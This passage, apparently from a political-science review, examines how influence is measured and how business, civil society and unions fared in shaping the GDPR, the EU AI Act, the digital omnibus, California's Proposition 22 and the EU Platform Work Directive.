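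It is also unclear how much change counts as influence. A group of oil companies wanted to stop the EU from creating a fund to compensate victims of oil spills, and the EU did not create one. The researcher who studied the case still judged that the group had little influence, because it had affected only technical questions. Dür reasonably objects that a group that achieves its main aim has been very influential.

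Researchers using the attributed influence method ask people, usually in a survey, which actors they consider influential. This costs little, and respondents can take every kind of influence into account, including private lobbying and threats to invest elsewhere. But the method measures reputation and can hide differences between issues, as Hunter's did in Atlanta. Respondents can also disagree, as on EU trade policy, where NGOs complained that business had all the influence and business lobbyists complained about the power of NGOs. Experts may simply repeat the common belief that big companies are powerful.

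Preference attainment compares what a group wanted with what it got. One version, which Gerald Schneider and Konstantin Baltz used to study 15 Commission proposals, measures how far a national government's position moved towards the group:

influence = |group's ideal − ministry's first position| − |group's ideal − final national position|

Suppose a company wants websites to be able to keep tracking data for 24 months. The ministry first proposes 6 months, and the government finally supports 12. The company's score is |24 − 6| − |24 − 12|, or 6 months. But if the ministry had proposed 12 months from the start and stuck to it, the score would be zero, which could mean several different things:

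| What happened | First position | Final position | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company lobbied and persuaded the ministry to move | 6 months | 12 months | 6 |
| The ministry expected the company to object and started at 12 | 12 months | 12 months | 0 |
| Privacy groups would have got the period cut to 6 if the company had not lobbied | 12 months | 12 months | 0 |
| The company had no effect | 12 months | 12 months | 0 |

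One way to measure influence is to take the distance between the company's ideal outcome and the final result. Because any influence should affect the result, this measure avoids scoring the case of the cautious ministry as zero. But it gives all four cases the same score, including the one in which the company did nothing. It also gives a high score to Dahl's chameleon, a legislator who predicts which position will win and adopts it.

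Researchers can apply preference attainment to many laws at once, and some errors may cancel out over a large number of cases. But they have to know what each group wanted, and groups may exaggerate their demands to bargain. They also need to weight the issues by their importance to each group, because a company that gets its way on only a fifth of them may have won every one it cared about.

Measuring influence by how close a group's position is to the outcome can also understate the influence of groups with extreme positions. Such a group can pull the outcome a long way towards its position and still end up further from it than its rivals. Dür thinks this may be why a study that scored countries by their closeness to the final text of the 1992 climate convention rated the United States as much less influential than the EU or Japan.

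Dür expects process tracing to underestimate influence and preference attainment to overestimate it, so he recommends combining them. The combination helps most when a researcher measures preference attainment across many laws and then uses process tracing on a few with surprising results. If the two methods conflict, there is no rule for deciding which to believe.

### Does the richer side win?

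The largest American test of whether money brings success is *Lobbying and Policy Change*, which Frank Baumgartner and four colleagues published in 2009. They asked randomly chosen lobbyists in Washington what issue they had worked on most recently, which produced 98 issues. For each one, they identified everyone lobbying, grouped those who wanted the same outcome into sides, and followed the issue for four years. They found that a group's money was a weak predictor of its success and that the side that spent more on lobbying won about half the time. Dür reports that business did only slightly better than other groups in the study.

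One reason is that rich and poor groups were often on the same side. A large company might be allied with a consumer group against another large company. Another is that on about six in ten issues, policy was the same after four years, regardless of who had spent money. But Baumgartner and his colleagues argued that existing policy already reflected earlier inequalities, so a study of new changes would miss the advantages that rich groups had won in the past.

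Their sample also began with issues that lobbyists were already working on, so the problems of people who could not afford a lobbyist were less likely to be included. The finding is good evidence that money does not reliably win an open fight between organised groups, but we can learn much less from it about which fights take place.

Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page took a different approach in *Testing Theories of American Politics* in 2014. They collected 1,779 questions from national opinion surveys between 1981 and 2002 about possible changes in federal policy, and checked whether the government adopted each change within four years. For every question, they estimated the views of people in the middle of the income distribution and of people at the 90th percentile. They also recorded the positions of 43 powerful interest groups and combined them as follows:

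net alignment = ln(F + 1) − ln(O + 1)

F is the number of groups in favour and O is the number opposed, and groups that felt less strongly count as half. If four groups strongly favour a change and none opposes it, the result is ln 5 − ln 1, or 1.61. Because of the logarithms, each extra group on the same side adds less than the one before, which is sensible when lobbyists repeat one another.

Gilens and Page then put each set of preferences on a scale from 0 to 1 and estimated its separate effect. The effect was 0.76 for affluent citizens, 0.56 for interest groups and 0.03 for average citizens, which was indistinguishable from zero. Business groups had an effect of 0.43, compared with 0.24 for mass-membership organisations such as unions. These results count against the kind of pluralism in which elected politicians mainly anticipate what ordinary voters want, but they fit a version in which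 organised groups have influence and business groups have the most.

Critics replied that average and affluent Americans usually want the same things. Omar Bashir argued in 2015 that the two groups' views were so closely correlated that the statistical method could miss influence by average citizens. In 2017, J. Alexander Branham, Stuart Soroka and Christopher Wlezien found that majorities of the two groups disagreed in only 185 of 1,779 cases. The affluent got their way in 53 per cent of these and average Americans in 47 per cent.

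Gilens had already answered a similar criticism by saying that citizens who get what they want only because the affluent agree with them are relying on coincidence, which Brian Barry would have called luck. The critics are right that average Americans often get the policies they want, and that a nearly even split is hard to describe as rule by the rich. But a count of wins cannot establish influence either, since someone may win only because the law stays as it is. Neither side can say much about obscure rules, because survey companies seldom ask the public about them.

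### When business loses in Europe

In *Interest group success in the European Union*, Dür, Bernhagen and Marshall (2015) collected the positions of more than a thousand groups and companies on 70 laws that the European Commission proposed between 2008 and 2010. They found that business was less successful overall than citizen groups, but could protect its interests when there was little conflict between interest groups or when the European Parliament had a restricted role.

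They explain this by noting that the Commission and the Parliament often favour more regulation, as citizen groups do, while companies more often defend the existing law. In their later book, *The Political Influence of Business in the European Union*, Dür, Marshall and Bernhagen reach the slightly different conclusion that business is no more influential than other interests, and they again stress the role of public officials. Heike Klüver's earlier comparison of 56 laws also suggests that business has no greater influence.

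As with the DSA, whether lobbying counts as successful depends on the baseline. If a proposed privacy law would cost an industry €100 million a year and lobbying cuts this to €60 million, the industry loses €60 million compared with the existing law but gains €40 million compared with the proposal. Measured against the existing law, citizen groups can therefore be more successful than business even when business has moved the final text further.

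For technology law, the two conditions matter more than the overall score. The GDPR, the DSA and the AI Act all involved open conflict and a strong Parliament, so on this evidence companies should have done relatively badly in the main legislation. They should do better in the technical standards and guidelines that follow, where fewer groups take part and MEPs have less control.

### Quiet politics

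In *Quiet Politics and Business Power* (2011), Pepper Culpepper made public attention central to his explanation of business influence. He studied how France, Germany, Japan and the Netherlands regulate hostile takeovers, in which one company buys another against the wishes of the target's managers. Many people can lose their jobs in a takeover, but the rules are technical and most voters ignore them, so the issue has low salience. Culpepper found that organised managers usually got the rules they wanted, whether they wanted to allow takeovers or prevent them.

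In his account, managers did not need donations to gain influence. Politicians had little to gain from learning a subject that voters did not follow, so they deferred to managers, who understood it. Governments often handed the drafting to informal working groups in which business was strong, and journalists depended on managers for information. These advantages lost much of their value when the public became interested. Executive pay, for example, is also a technical part of company law, but it angers voters, which gives politicians a reason to overrule managers.

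Culpepper's argument helps to reconcile the other studies. Surveys cover issues that the public has heard of, and the lobbyists in Baumgartner's study named issues on which people were actively lobbying. The samples therefore contain fewer of the quiet issues on which Culpepper expects business to do best. His argument also fits the finding by Dür and colleagues that business does better when conflict is low, although conflict differs from salience, since two industries can fight hard over a technical standard without any newspaper reporting it.

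Both sides try to change how much attention an issue gets. Campaigners try to get it into the newspapers, while a company may prefer to deal with it in a technical committee. If the company succeeds, low salience is partly a result of its power. Newspapers may also start covering a rule only after companies appear to be losing, in which case the coverage did not cause the defeat. Researchers who want to test Culpepper's argument on AI standards or privacy guidelines should therefore measure press coverage before the outcome becomes clear, and check who was trying to increase or limit it.

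## Who got what they wanted in European data and AI law

If Dür and colleagues are right, companies should have got relatively little of what they wanted from the GDPR. Researchers can check this more easily for the GDPR than for most laws because many of the lobbyists' position papers are public. Researchers who have studied it agree that the better-funded side did not simply win, but they disagree about how successful it was.

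### Companies on both sides of the GDPR

Companies lobbied both for and against the GDPR. In *Choosing lobbying sides*, Atikcan and Chalmers (2018) used new lobbying data to explain why groups chose the side they did, and found that a group's main economic sector mattered most. Finance and retail firms had a reason to oppose the law because they faced costs that others did not. A larger and more varied group of firms, with more lobbying capacity, supported it. This is another reason not to count all business budgets as resources for one side.

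However, a company could support the GDPR without wanting strict rules. A company that operates across Europe may welcome one law in place of 28 national ones and still lobby to weaken the law's rules on consent. A researcher who sorts firms into supporters and opponents would call this company a supporter, even though comparing its demands with the final text might show that it mostly wanted less protection.

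Companies' requests also changed over time. *Shifting Battlegrounds* examined every lobby document from two GDPR consultations, obtained through a freedom of information request. It used a topic model, a statistical method that identifies subjects by finding words that tend to appear together. Companies first tried to influence what the law would include and exclude, and later dealt with the more specific interests of other groups. The method shows what companies talked about but not whether officials listened. The early stage still matters because a company that keeps a subject out of the first draft never needs an MEP to table an amendment on it. LobbyPlag, which started from MEPs' amendments, could not have detected that kind of success.

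### Money and success before the proposal

*Big money buys influence in Brussels* (Redert, 2016) compares the Commission's 2010 outline of its data protection plans with the proposal it published in January 2012, and checks the changes against 120 position papers from the consultation in between. About two-thirds of the groups were at least partly successful. Groups with large budgets or many lobbyists did no better than the rest, and many successful groups had little money and few staff. Only 8.7 per cent of the sample, including Google and Facebook, had budgets above €2 million, while many groups used the equivalent of one employee for one day a week.

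Redert attributes the small groups' success to public opinion and media coverage. The timing makes this doubtful, since the consultation closed in January 2011 and the GDPR attracted little public attention until Edward Snowden's revelations in June 2013. One of his examples of a successful small group is a trade association, the European federation of market research organisations, which lobbied over anonymous data. Its success suggests that a small business group could do well without much money, but it does not show that citizens could.

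A success rate for each group can also hide differences in what the groups won. If nine small groups each get a definition clarified and one large company gets a costly duty removed, all ten may count as successful. Lobbyists told Redert that money could not buy policy, but that it paid for an office in Brussels and for studies by well-known research institutions. The office and the studies may be more useful in later stages of the process, which his comparison did not cover.

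### From the Commission's draft to the final law

*The Politics of Datafication* (Hildén, 2019) compares lobbyists' position papers with each EU institution's version of the GDPR. Business groups dominated the consultations, but the Commission's proposal was closer to what civil society groups wanted. MEPs were very open to business demands until Snowden's revelations, which allowed supporters of privacy to push for stronger rules. Public attention had little effect in the Council, where national governments mostly agreed with business and wanted to keep exceptions for their own public-interest uses of data. The final GDPR resembled the Council's version more than the Parliament's, so Hildén concludes that business interests prevailed in many instances.

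These results are hard to explain with a simple version of either theory. Companies had much the same budgets in July 2013 as in May, but the Parliament became less receptive to them, which a count of resources would not have predicted. Pluralists can attribute the change to MEPs' fear of voters, but then they have to explain why governments, which also face elections, reacted so little. This may be partly because ministers and their officials negotiate mostly in private, which makes it harder for voters to know whom to blame.

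Hildén also argues that a "big data paradigm", the belief that collecting and sharing personal data brings progress, security and innovation, limited the options policymakers considered. It resembles the view of digital trade that Li found among American officials. Companies gained from the big data paradigm, but governments had their own reasons to hold it, because they also wanted data for policing and public services. The belief alone is therefore weak evidence of companies' power.

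### The right to be forgotten

The dispute over the right to be forgotten shows why "business against civil society" can be a misleading description. This right, in Article 17 of the GDPR, lets people have an organisation delete their data in certain circumstances. EU law already included a right to erasure, so much of the dispute was about what a website that had published someone's data must do about copies on other sites.

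Christou and Rashid, in *Interest Group Lobbying in the European Union*, used two consultations held between 2009 and 2011 and later lobbying documents to identify what groups wanted, and checked their account with 15 interviews. They measured preference attainment and did not claim that any group caused the result.

Viviane Reding, the justice commissioner, wanted a strong new right, and the consumer organisation BEUC supported her. Companies wanted to do less. eBay said the duties would be difficult to carry out, and Facebook warned that services might have to monitor people across the internet to comply. EDRi was a natural ally for BEUC, but like Facebook it wanted the duty narrowed, in its case because it feared that companies would delete lawful material to avoid liability. The Center for Democracy and Technology, a US digital rights group, had similar concerns about free expression.

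The duty and the fines changed at each stage:

| Stage | What the first website must do about copies | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|
| Commission's early draft | Make sure that others erase them | Higher than in the published proposal |
| Commission's proposal (2012) | Take reasonable steps to tell others about the request | €500,000, or 1% of a company's worldwide turnover |
| Parliament's version | Take reasonable steps to have them erased, but only if it had no legal justification for publishing the data | Higher than in the final law |
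| Final law | Take reasonable steps to tell other organisations that control the data | €20 million, or 4% of worldwide turnover |

The result on copies was close to what EDRi and the companies wanted and well short of Reding's early draft. The companies lost on fines, which most civil society groups wanted to be high enough to matter. Christou and Rashid conclude that nobody clearly won overall, and that alliances between usual opponents ("strange bedfellows") did well because officials wanted a compromise with broad support.

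How much this alliance mattered is uncertain. Companies and the US government had got the duty weakened before the Commission published its proposal, and most governments in the Council cared mainly about the economic effects, so companies might have won this point without EDRi. EDRi may have been lucky in Barry's sense, since stronger actors happened to want the same thing. The report by Jan Philipp Albrecht, the rapporteur, is better evidence that the alliance mattered, because it adopted the argument about free expression and Albrecht was a Green with no obvious reason to help Facebook.

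### Why the studies disagree

Some of the disagreement arises because the studies measured success at different stages. Redert's study stops in 2012, when the Commission's proposal was relatively favourable to civil society. Hildén's continues to the final law, by which time the Council had made the text more favourable to business. A group could therefore score well in Redert's study and then lose its gains three years later.

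Judgments of who won also depend on the baseline. Hildén found the Commission's proposal close to civil society's positions, while Christou and Rashid found that lobbying had weakened one of its clauses before publication. Both can be right, because lobbying can move a proposal towards business and still leave it closer to civil society. Matti Minkkinen judged the civil society coalition "relatively successful" on the GDPR. Campaigners gained rules that reach companies outside Europe and much larger fines than under the 1995 directive that the GDPR replaced, but they lost a good deal compared with the Parliament's text.

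Hildén found that Snowden's revelations had no significant effect on the Council, but Christou and Rashid credit them with the law's wider geographical scope and partly with its larger fines. Differences in how they measured influence do not explain this disagreement. One possible explanation is that the revelations were mainly about American companies and American and British agencies, so governments that wanted to protect their own industries could extend the rules to foreign companies without giving up much themselves. Comparing each government's position before and after June 2013 would be a better test than looking only at the final text.

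Together, these studies are evidence against the idea that the groups with the largest budgets decided the GDPR's contents, although none establishes how the law would have looked without lobbying. Companies did better in the Council than in the Parliament, and they did not all want the same things.

### What groups wanted from the AI Act

Tallberg, Lundgren and Geith (2024), in *AI regulation in the European Union*, analysed a consultation that the Commission held between February and June 2020, before it drafted the AI Act. Of the 1,216 responses, they excluded those from private citizens, organisations outside the EU and respondents who did not identify themselves, which left 505. About 40 per cent of those came from companies and business associations.

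The Commission had asked respondents to rate several concerns about AI, such as threats to safety and discrimination, from 1 ("not important at all") to 5 ("very important"). It also asked how important various legal requirements were, such as human oversight and record-keeping. The researchers averaged the answers to six questions on each subject and estimated the following scores:

| | Concern about AI | Support for strict requirements |
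|---|---|---|
| Companies and business associations | 3.92 | 4.18 |
| Academic institutions | 4.39 | 4.54 |
| NGOs | 4.60 | 4.72 |
| Others, including unions and public authorities | 4.57 | 4.76 |

Business groups wanted laxer rules than other groups did, but they did not oppose regulation altogether. Technology companies wanted about as much regulation as other businesses, although they seemed slightly less worried about AI. The gap between business and other groups was larger in countries with stronger commercial AI sectors.

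These scores probably understate the conflict, because a company can easily agree that human oversight is important and still oppose a detailed rule on who must do it and who pays if it fails. Respondents' written comments were further apart than their scores. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, for example, warned that strict liability would have "a chilling effect on innovation". PICUM, an NGO that works on behalf of undocumented migrants, wanted outside experts to check that companies complied. The questionnaire also did not cover the dispute created by the release of ChatGPT, more than two years after the consultation.

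### The dispute over general-purpose models

The Commission's 2021 proposal regulated AI mainly according to its use. A company that sold software for sorting job applications would face strict rules, but the developer of the general-purpose model it relied on would not. This suited the developers because other companies would do most of the compliance work. ChatGPT, released in November 2022, drew attention to the models themselves.

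In March 2023 the Parliament's two rapporteurs, Brando Benifei and Dragoș Tudorache, proposed to classify systems that produce complex text without human oversight as high-risk. MEPs registered 67 meetings with lobbyists about AI that March, more than in any other month of 2023, according to Corporate Europe Observatory's *Byte by byte*. By June the Parliament had dropped the idea and proposed separate duties for the developers of "foundation models", its term for models that others can adapt to many tasks. Developers would have to show how they dealt with foreseeable risks, and those whose models generated content would also have to publish a summary of the copyrighted material used in training.

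Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group, inferred that the companies' efforts had worked. That may be correct, but right-wing MEPs such as Axel Voss had also criticised the March proposal for treating harmless activities as high-risk. The Parliament might therefore have changed course even without the meetings.

Corporate Europe Observatory's counts show very unequal access. MEPs registered 277 meetings on AI between January and mid-October 2023, of which 185 were with companies and trade associations and about one in ten with civil society. Senior Commission officials had 97 such meetings, 84 of them with industry, twelve with civil society and one with academics. Google alone had ten meetings with commissioners or their personal staff. The figures come from public records, but the organisation classified the participants itself. "Industry" also covers companies that wanted different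 things, so the counts don't show how many meetings were about weakening the rules.

The Parliament, the Council and the Commission negotiated the final text from June to December 2023, and companies used several resources to influence it. Meta gave governments a 134-page table listing each institution's position alongside the company's own wording for dozens of articles, with reasons. Few NGOs have enough lawyers and engineers to do that. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company would leave the EU if it could not comply. The threat was never very credible, and he soon withdrew it.

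The companies' most useful allies may have been European. Mistral AI, a French start-up founded in May 2023, had raised €105 million, and France hoped it would become a European rival to OpenAI. Its adviser Cédric O, a former French digital minister, argued that the proposed rules would in effect prohibit European language models. He also helped organise an open letter from 150 companies opposing the rules. In November 2023, France, Germany and Italy proposed codes of conduct for foundation models instead of binding rules. Mistral had few jobs and little investment that it could threaten to withdraw, but officials could still worry about losing the industry they hoped it would build. Structural power can therefore come from expected investment as well as existing jobs, and researchers would miss this source if they measured only lobbying budgets and employee numbers.

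### What the companies got

The institutions reached a deal in December 2023. The Act requires developers of general-purpose models to document them, give information to companies that build on them, and have a policy for complying with copyright law. Developers whose models pose "systemic risk" must also assess and reduce those risks, report serious incidents, and protect the models from theft. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. These duties have applied to new models since August 2025.

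A code of practice gives developers more detailed instructions for complying with the Act. Independent experts led the drafting, which involved nearly 1,000 participants, and the Commission published the code in July 2025. Signing is voluntary. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral signed, xAI accepted only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign because it thought the code went beyond the Act.

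The companies' position papers from 2023 make it possible to compare their demands with the result:

| What companies wanted | What they got |
|---|---|
| Duties only for the most capable models, and only in high-risk uses (Google) | Basic duties for nearly all general-purpose models, and further duties for the most capable ones whatever their use |
| No duty to disclose copyrighted training material (Google, Microsoft, Meta) | Developers must publish a summary of the content used in training |
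| No mention of independent experts (Microsoft) | The Act does not require outside testing; the code does for models with systemic risk, with exceptions |
| No reporting of environmental impact (Google, Meta), or only of energy efficiency (Microsoft) | Developers must record the model's energy use but not its wider environmental effects |
| Disclosure rules only for deepfakes (Google), or for images, audio and video (Microsoft) | Chatbots must also tell people that they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious |

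The companies clearly lost on copyright disclosure and chatbots. They did better on environmental reporting and outside testing, at least in the Act itself. Developers that publish their models under an open licence also got exemptions from some basic duties, which suited both Mistral and Meta. Before the December deal, Corporate Europe Observatory wrote that the companies had largely prevented the requirements it thought necessary. That judgement looks premature given the binding duties in the final Act.

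Whether the companies did well overall again depends on the baseline. Compared with the 2021 proposal, which contained no specific duties for these models, the companies lost. But the March 2023 proposal would have classified many of their products as high-risk, and the Parliament's June text would have made every developer of a foundation model deal with risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. In the final Act, only developers of models with systemic risk have a similar duty. France, Germany and Italy did not get a purely voluntary system, but they may have helped limit the strictest rules to a few models.

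Culpepper's idea of quiet politics implies that companies should do better once a subject moves from Parliament to technical drafting, and the code is a useful test of this. On outside testing, companies did slightly worse in the code than in the Act. This may be because AI safety researchers and campaigners followed the drafting closely, so it was not quiet even though it was technical. However, this is only one provision, and Meta could avoid the code's requirement by not signing.

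### The digital omnibus

On 19 November 2025 the Commission proposed to amend many of these laws at once. The package, called the digital omnibus, covers the AI Act, the GDPR, the rules on cookies and the Data Act, which governs access to data from connected products. It would save businesses €5 billion by 2029, on the estimate reported by Rijo (2026), in *Explaining Digital Omnibus*. The changes to the AI Act moved through the institutions separately and much faster than the rest:

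| | AI Act | GDPR and other data rules |
|---|---|---|
| What the Commission proposed | Delay the high-risk rules by up to 16 months | Narrow the definition of personal data, make AI training easier and change the cookie rules |
| What changed in negotiations | Fixed dates for the delay and new bans on some harmful uses of AI | The Council restored the existing definition of personal data but kept easier AI training |
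| Position in early December 2026 | In force since 27 July 2026 | The Council has a negotiating position; the Parliament does not |

#### A delay for the AI Act

Rules for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as software that sorts job applications, will apply from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026, according to Leaseurope, which represents leasing companies. Rules for high-risk systems built into products will apply from August 2028. The new law also bans some uses of AI, including producing child sexual abuse material and intimate deepfakes without the subject's consent, according to ALFIE's *EU AI Act implementation*. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that the law also gives a larger enforcement role to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models.

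In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus, ASML and Mistral, publicly called for a two-year pause in parts of the AI Act. The Commission refused that month but proposed a delay in November. The companies may have changed its mind, but the technical standards had also missed another deadline in August. Without standards, companies would have had to comply with rules whose details were still unsettled, so the Commission would have had a reason to delay even without any lobbying.

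Companies did not get everything they wanted. *Europe's red-tape bonfire has pleased almost no one* (Stan, 2026) reports that industry found deregulation too slow, while digital rights groups said it went too far. The Slovenian regulator AKOS notes in *Digital Omnibus Package on Artificial Intelligence adopted* that the AI Act still regulates according to risk. Raposo (2026) thinks the Act overregulates and calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*. But a delay is worth more to companies than the compliance costs it postpones, because it gives them until the end of 2027 to ask for further cuts.

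#### A slower fight over personal data

The data part met more resistance. Under the Commission's new definition, information would have counted as personal data only for a company able to identify the person. Other companies holding the same information would have fallen outside the GDPR. By February 2026 a compromise text in the Council had dropped this change, which Digital Watch's *EU drops revised GDPR personal data definition amid regulatory pressure* links to pressure from regulators. EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus* (2026) welcomed the compromise but still called for the EU to reject the whole proposal.

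The Council of the EU agreed its full position on the Digital Omnibus on 21 October 2026. The position keeps the existing definition of personal data and adds standards for pseudonymisation, which replaces names and other identifiers with codes (White, *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*). But it also makes it easier to train AI on personal data, a change NGOs had criticised as a blanket permission (Stroebele Romero, 2026, *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co* ["EU states decide on cookie banners, AI training and more"]). The privacy group noyb, founded by Max Schrems, had attacked a leaked draft as the "digital expropriation" of Europeans for the benefit of AI companies (*KI*).

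The Council took longer to agree on trade secrets than on most of the GDPR changes. Germany, France, Italy, Spain, Austria and Portugal wanted more protection for them, according to Agence Europe's *Trade secrets, rules on cookies and reporting of cyber incidents*. The Data Act can require manufacturers of connected machines or cars to share the data these products generate, but in some cases manufacturers can refuse to protect their secrets. The Commission's proposal added further grounds for refusal, including the risk that the data would leak to countries outside the EU. Stronger protection helps manufacturers but can hurt repair shops and other businesses that need the data, so the governments were choosing between companies as much as between business and citizens.

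In the Parliament, MEPs are divided along much the same lines as in 2013. noyb's website GDPR-OMNIBUS scores each political group by subtracting the number of its amendments that would reduce privacy from the number that would strengthen it. The Greens scored +17 (25 minus 8), while the Social Democrats and the Left each scored +12. MEPs in all three groups also tabled amendments that noyb considered harmful. The scores depend on noyb's judgement of what reduces privacy, and they weight minor and major amendments equally.

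#### Did the rules loosen because attention faded?

Power resources theorists would expect companies to regain influence after a scandal. Angry voters can defeat a rich industry, but they soon turn to other subjects, while companies keep their lobbyists and lawyers. The GDPR part of the omnibus fits this fairly well, because the GDPR became stricter after Snowden's revelations and the Commission proposed to loosen it more than a decade later.

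The AI Act fits Culpepper's account less well, because public attention to AI has grown since the Commission first proposed the law. The bans on deepfakes and abuse material suggest that attention still mattered. Many voters can understand and object to these uses of AI, but few follow when the rules for high-risk systems take effect. The law therefore became stricter on deepfakes and abuse material and looser on the timing of the high-risk rules, as Culpepper would predict.

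Governments' fear of falling behind economically could explain the omnibus even if attention had not declined. Its stated aims include making Europe more competitive in technology. If Lindblom was right about the privileged position of business, the Commission might have proposed much of the package even if the companies had not campaigned. Internal drafts from before July 2025 would help show whether the Commission had already planned a delay.

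Pluralists can point to the opposition to the data changes. On 19 November 2026, a year after the Commission's proposal, a broad coalition asked legislators not to sacrifice citizens' rights for simplification, in LDH's *Un an plus tard, une large coalition lance un appel aux législateurs* (2026) ("One year later, a broad coalition appeals to legislators"). The Commission had also failed to get the Council to accept its new definition of personal data. But if regulators were the decisive opponents, competition between interest groups explains only part of this resistance. The GDPR had strengthened those regulators and brought them together in a European board. Korpi's critics would point out that an institution may have become a resource in itself.

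Party politics has also slowed the data changes. In early December the Parliament paused its negotiations because of a split within its largest group, the European People's Party, according to *Digital Omnibus* by Svenskt Näringsliv, the Swedish business confederation. The confederation wants deeper cuts and has proposed seven amendments with other Nordic business groups. If the split lasts, opponents of the omnibus may keep more of the existing GDPR than they could have secured with their own resources.

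## Workers and unions in the making of technology rules

Unions have played little part in making the laws on privacy and general-purpose AI. They have been much more active where technology affects pay, dismissal and jobs. Korpi built power resources theory to explain such disputes, so they are a fairer test of it than the GDPR.

### Four kinds of labour power

Korpi compared labour movements mainly by membership and allies in government. More recent researchers sort workers' resources into several types, starting from two that the sociologist Erik Olin Wright proposed in 2000. Workers have structural power if they can stop work and their employer cannot easily replace them. They have associational power if they are organised. Refslund and Arnholtz add institutional power, which comes from legal rights, courts and bargaining systems, as well as power from alliances and power from ideas.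 Other researchers combine the last two as societal power, meaning allies and public support.

These resources vary a great deal among the workers who have tried to influence technology rules:

| | Ride-hailing drivers | Hollywood writers and actors | AI researchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Associational | Scattered, with few union members | Industry-wide unions | No union at the main companies |
| Structural | Low, since the app can call another driver | High, since filming stops without them | High, since few people have their skills |
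| Institutional | Weak if the law treats them as self-employed | Industry-wide contracts and a right to strike | A right to organise that they have not used |
| Societal | Other unions, campaigners and some politicians | A public that knows their work | Press attention and access to officials |

Refslund and Arnholtz expect workers who are weak in the first two respects to rely on legal rights and allies instead. Employers have less need to organise than workers do. Some even benefit when other companies stay outside employers' associations, because competition from those companies holds down wages.

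### Proposition 22

Drivers classed as employees are entitled to a minimum wage and sick pay, but self-employed drivers usually are not. In 2019 California passed Assembly Bill 5 (AB 5), which presumed that workers were employees unless the company met certain legal tests. Uber, Lyft and three delivery companies responded with Proposition 22, a November 2020 ballot measure to make their drivers independent contractors with limited benefits.

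The five companies spent $204 million on Proposition 22, according to figures in the Los Angeles Times' *Billions have been spent on California's ballot measure battles* (2020). Unions led the opposition and raised $16 million. The measure passed with about 58 per cent of the vote, or nearly 10 million votes, according to Fox Rothschild's *Proposition 22 Survives* (2024). The companies therefore spent roughly $20 for every vote in favour.

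The companies behind Proposition 22 had allies as well as money. The presidents of a small business association, a drivers' group and a local branch of the NAACP, the civil rights organisation, signed the official ballot argument for the measure. The unions had allies too, including a black women's health group, but Governor Gavin Newsom, who had signed AB 5, took no position on Proposition 22.

It is hard to say how many votes the money changed. A late-October poll reported by the public broadcaster KQED found 46 per cent in favour, 42 per cent against and 12 per cent undecided. The measure could have reached 58 per cent only if nearly all the undecided voters chose it, some opponents changed their minds, or the poll was wrong. Judging by contributions listed in the Los Angeles Times, the side with more money won nine of the ten most expensive ballot contests in the state's digital records.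 In six of those, however, it only had to persuade people to vote no, which is usually easier. The exception was a 2016 cigarette tax, which passed although tobacco companies spent more than twice as much as its supporters.

The unions also had more money than they spent against Proposition 22. The Service Employees International Union (SEIU) gave $5 million to that campaign and almost $17 million to a campaign for higher property taxes on large companies, which failed on the same day. A union has to divide its money among many causes, whereas the question of drivers' status threatened Uber and Lyft's whole business.

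Proposition 22 also made the victory difficult to reverse, because the legislature needs a seven-eighths majority to amend it. The California Supreme Court upheld the measure unanimously in July 2024. The court left a second legal challenge undecided, according to Horvitz & Levy's *Supreme Court rejects a challenge to Prop. 22, defers judgment on another* (2024).

Labour recovered some ground in October 2025, when Newsom signed AB 1340, which lets more than 800,000 drivers join a union and negotiate collectively while remaining contractors. Uber and Lyft, which were consenters in Korpi's terms, accepted the law as part of an agreement with the SEIU, Newsom and legislators. In return, Newsom signed a bill that sharply cut the accident insurance the companies must carry, according to LexisNexis' *CA's New Rideshare Driver Unionization Law* (2025).

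Leathley reports in *California's Lyft and Uber drivers union is official* (2026) that the state labour board certified the California Gig Workers Union on 9 September 2026. The union had needed to show support from 30 per cent of active drivers. It has yet to negotiate a contract. Rideshare Drivers United, a rival group, argues in *Recognition Under AB 1340 Is One Step* (2026) that bargaining alone will not be enough against companies that set pay with secret algorithms. But the law obliges the companies to negotiate in good faith, so the drivers now have an institutional resource that most of them lacked in 2020.

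### The Platform Work Directive

The European Commission proposed its own presumption of employment in December 2021, after the platform companies had lobbied hard against it. According to *Uber Files 2*, a study by Observatoire des Multinationales for The Left group in the European Parliament, seven companies declared combined yearly lobbying budgets of €1.7 million to €2.2 million and 29 lobbyists in 2022. Their two trade associations declared another ten lobbyists but disclosed no budget.

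Paulic reports in *New study, published ahead of an European Parliament hearing* that by September 2021 the platforms had held more than a hundred meetings with the Commission's employment department. The platforms cited studies predicting that a directive could destroy half of the jobs concerned, but the Commission still proposed the presumption of employment.

Leïla Chaibi, an MEP from The Left, credits the workers. From 2019 she helped bring roughly 100 couriers and drivers from 25 countries to a series of forums in the Parliament, but she organised these events and so is not a neutral judge of them. Commission president Ursula von der Leyen had also promised in 2019 to look at platform workers' conditions. EU law gives unions another advantage, because the Commission must consult both them and employers before it proposes a law on working conditions. The couriers had little structural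 or associational power of their own, but they could use the access that older unions had won.

The companies did better later. The European Trade Union Confederation complained in *Uber Files* that amendments from centrist and centre-right MEPs exactly matched the demands of Move EU, one of the platforms' associations. As with LobbyPlag, the match may reflect agreement as much as power. A leak of Uber's internal documents in July 2022 drew attention to its lobbying. That October, unions demonstrated outside the Parliament on the day a former Uber lobbyist testified to MEPs (Euronews, 2022).

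Governments adopted the directive in October 2024. None voted against it and only Germany abstained, according to Thoughts of European's *Zero for 27* (2026). But the final text was somewhat weaker than earlier drafts. *A window of opportunity at risk* explains that those drafts listed concrete signs that a platform controls its workers, while the final version leaves governments to decide what counts as control.

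The directive also regulates the software that manages workers. Platforms must explain how automated systems judge performance, and only a human may suspend or dismiss someone. Platforms must consult workers' representatives before changing these systems and give workers a private channel for talking to one another. That channel could help because platform workers often depend on the company's own app to find their colleagues. Organising can be risky without legal protection. In 2020 an Italian court ruled that Deliveroo's system had unlawfully penalised riders for missing shifts, even when they were ill or on strike.

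### How far the directive has got

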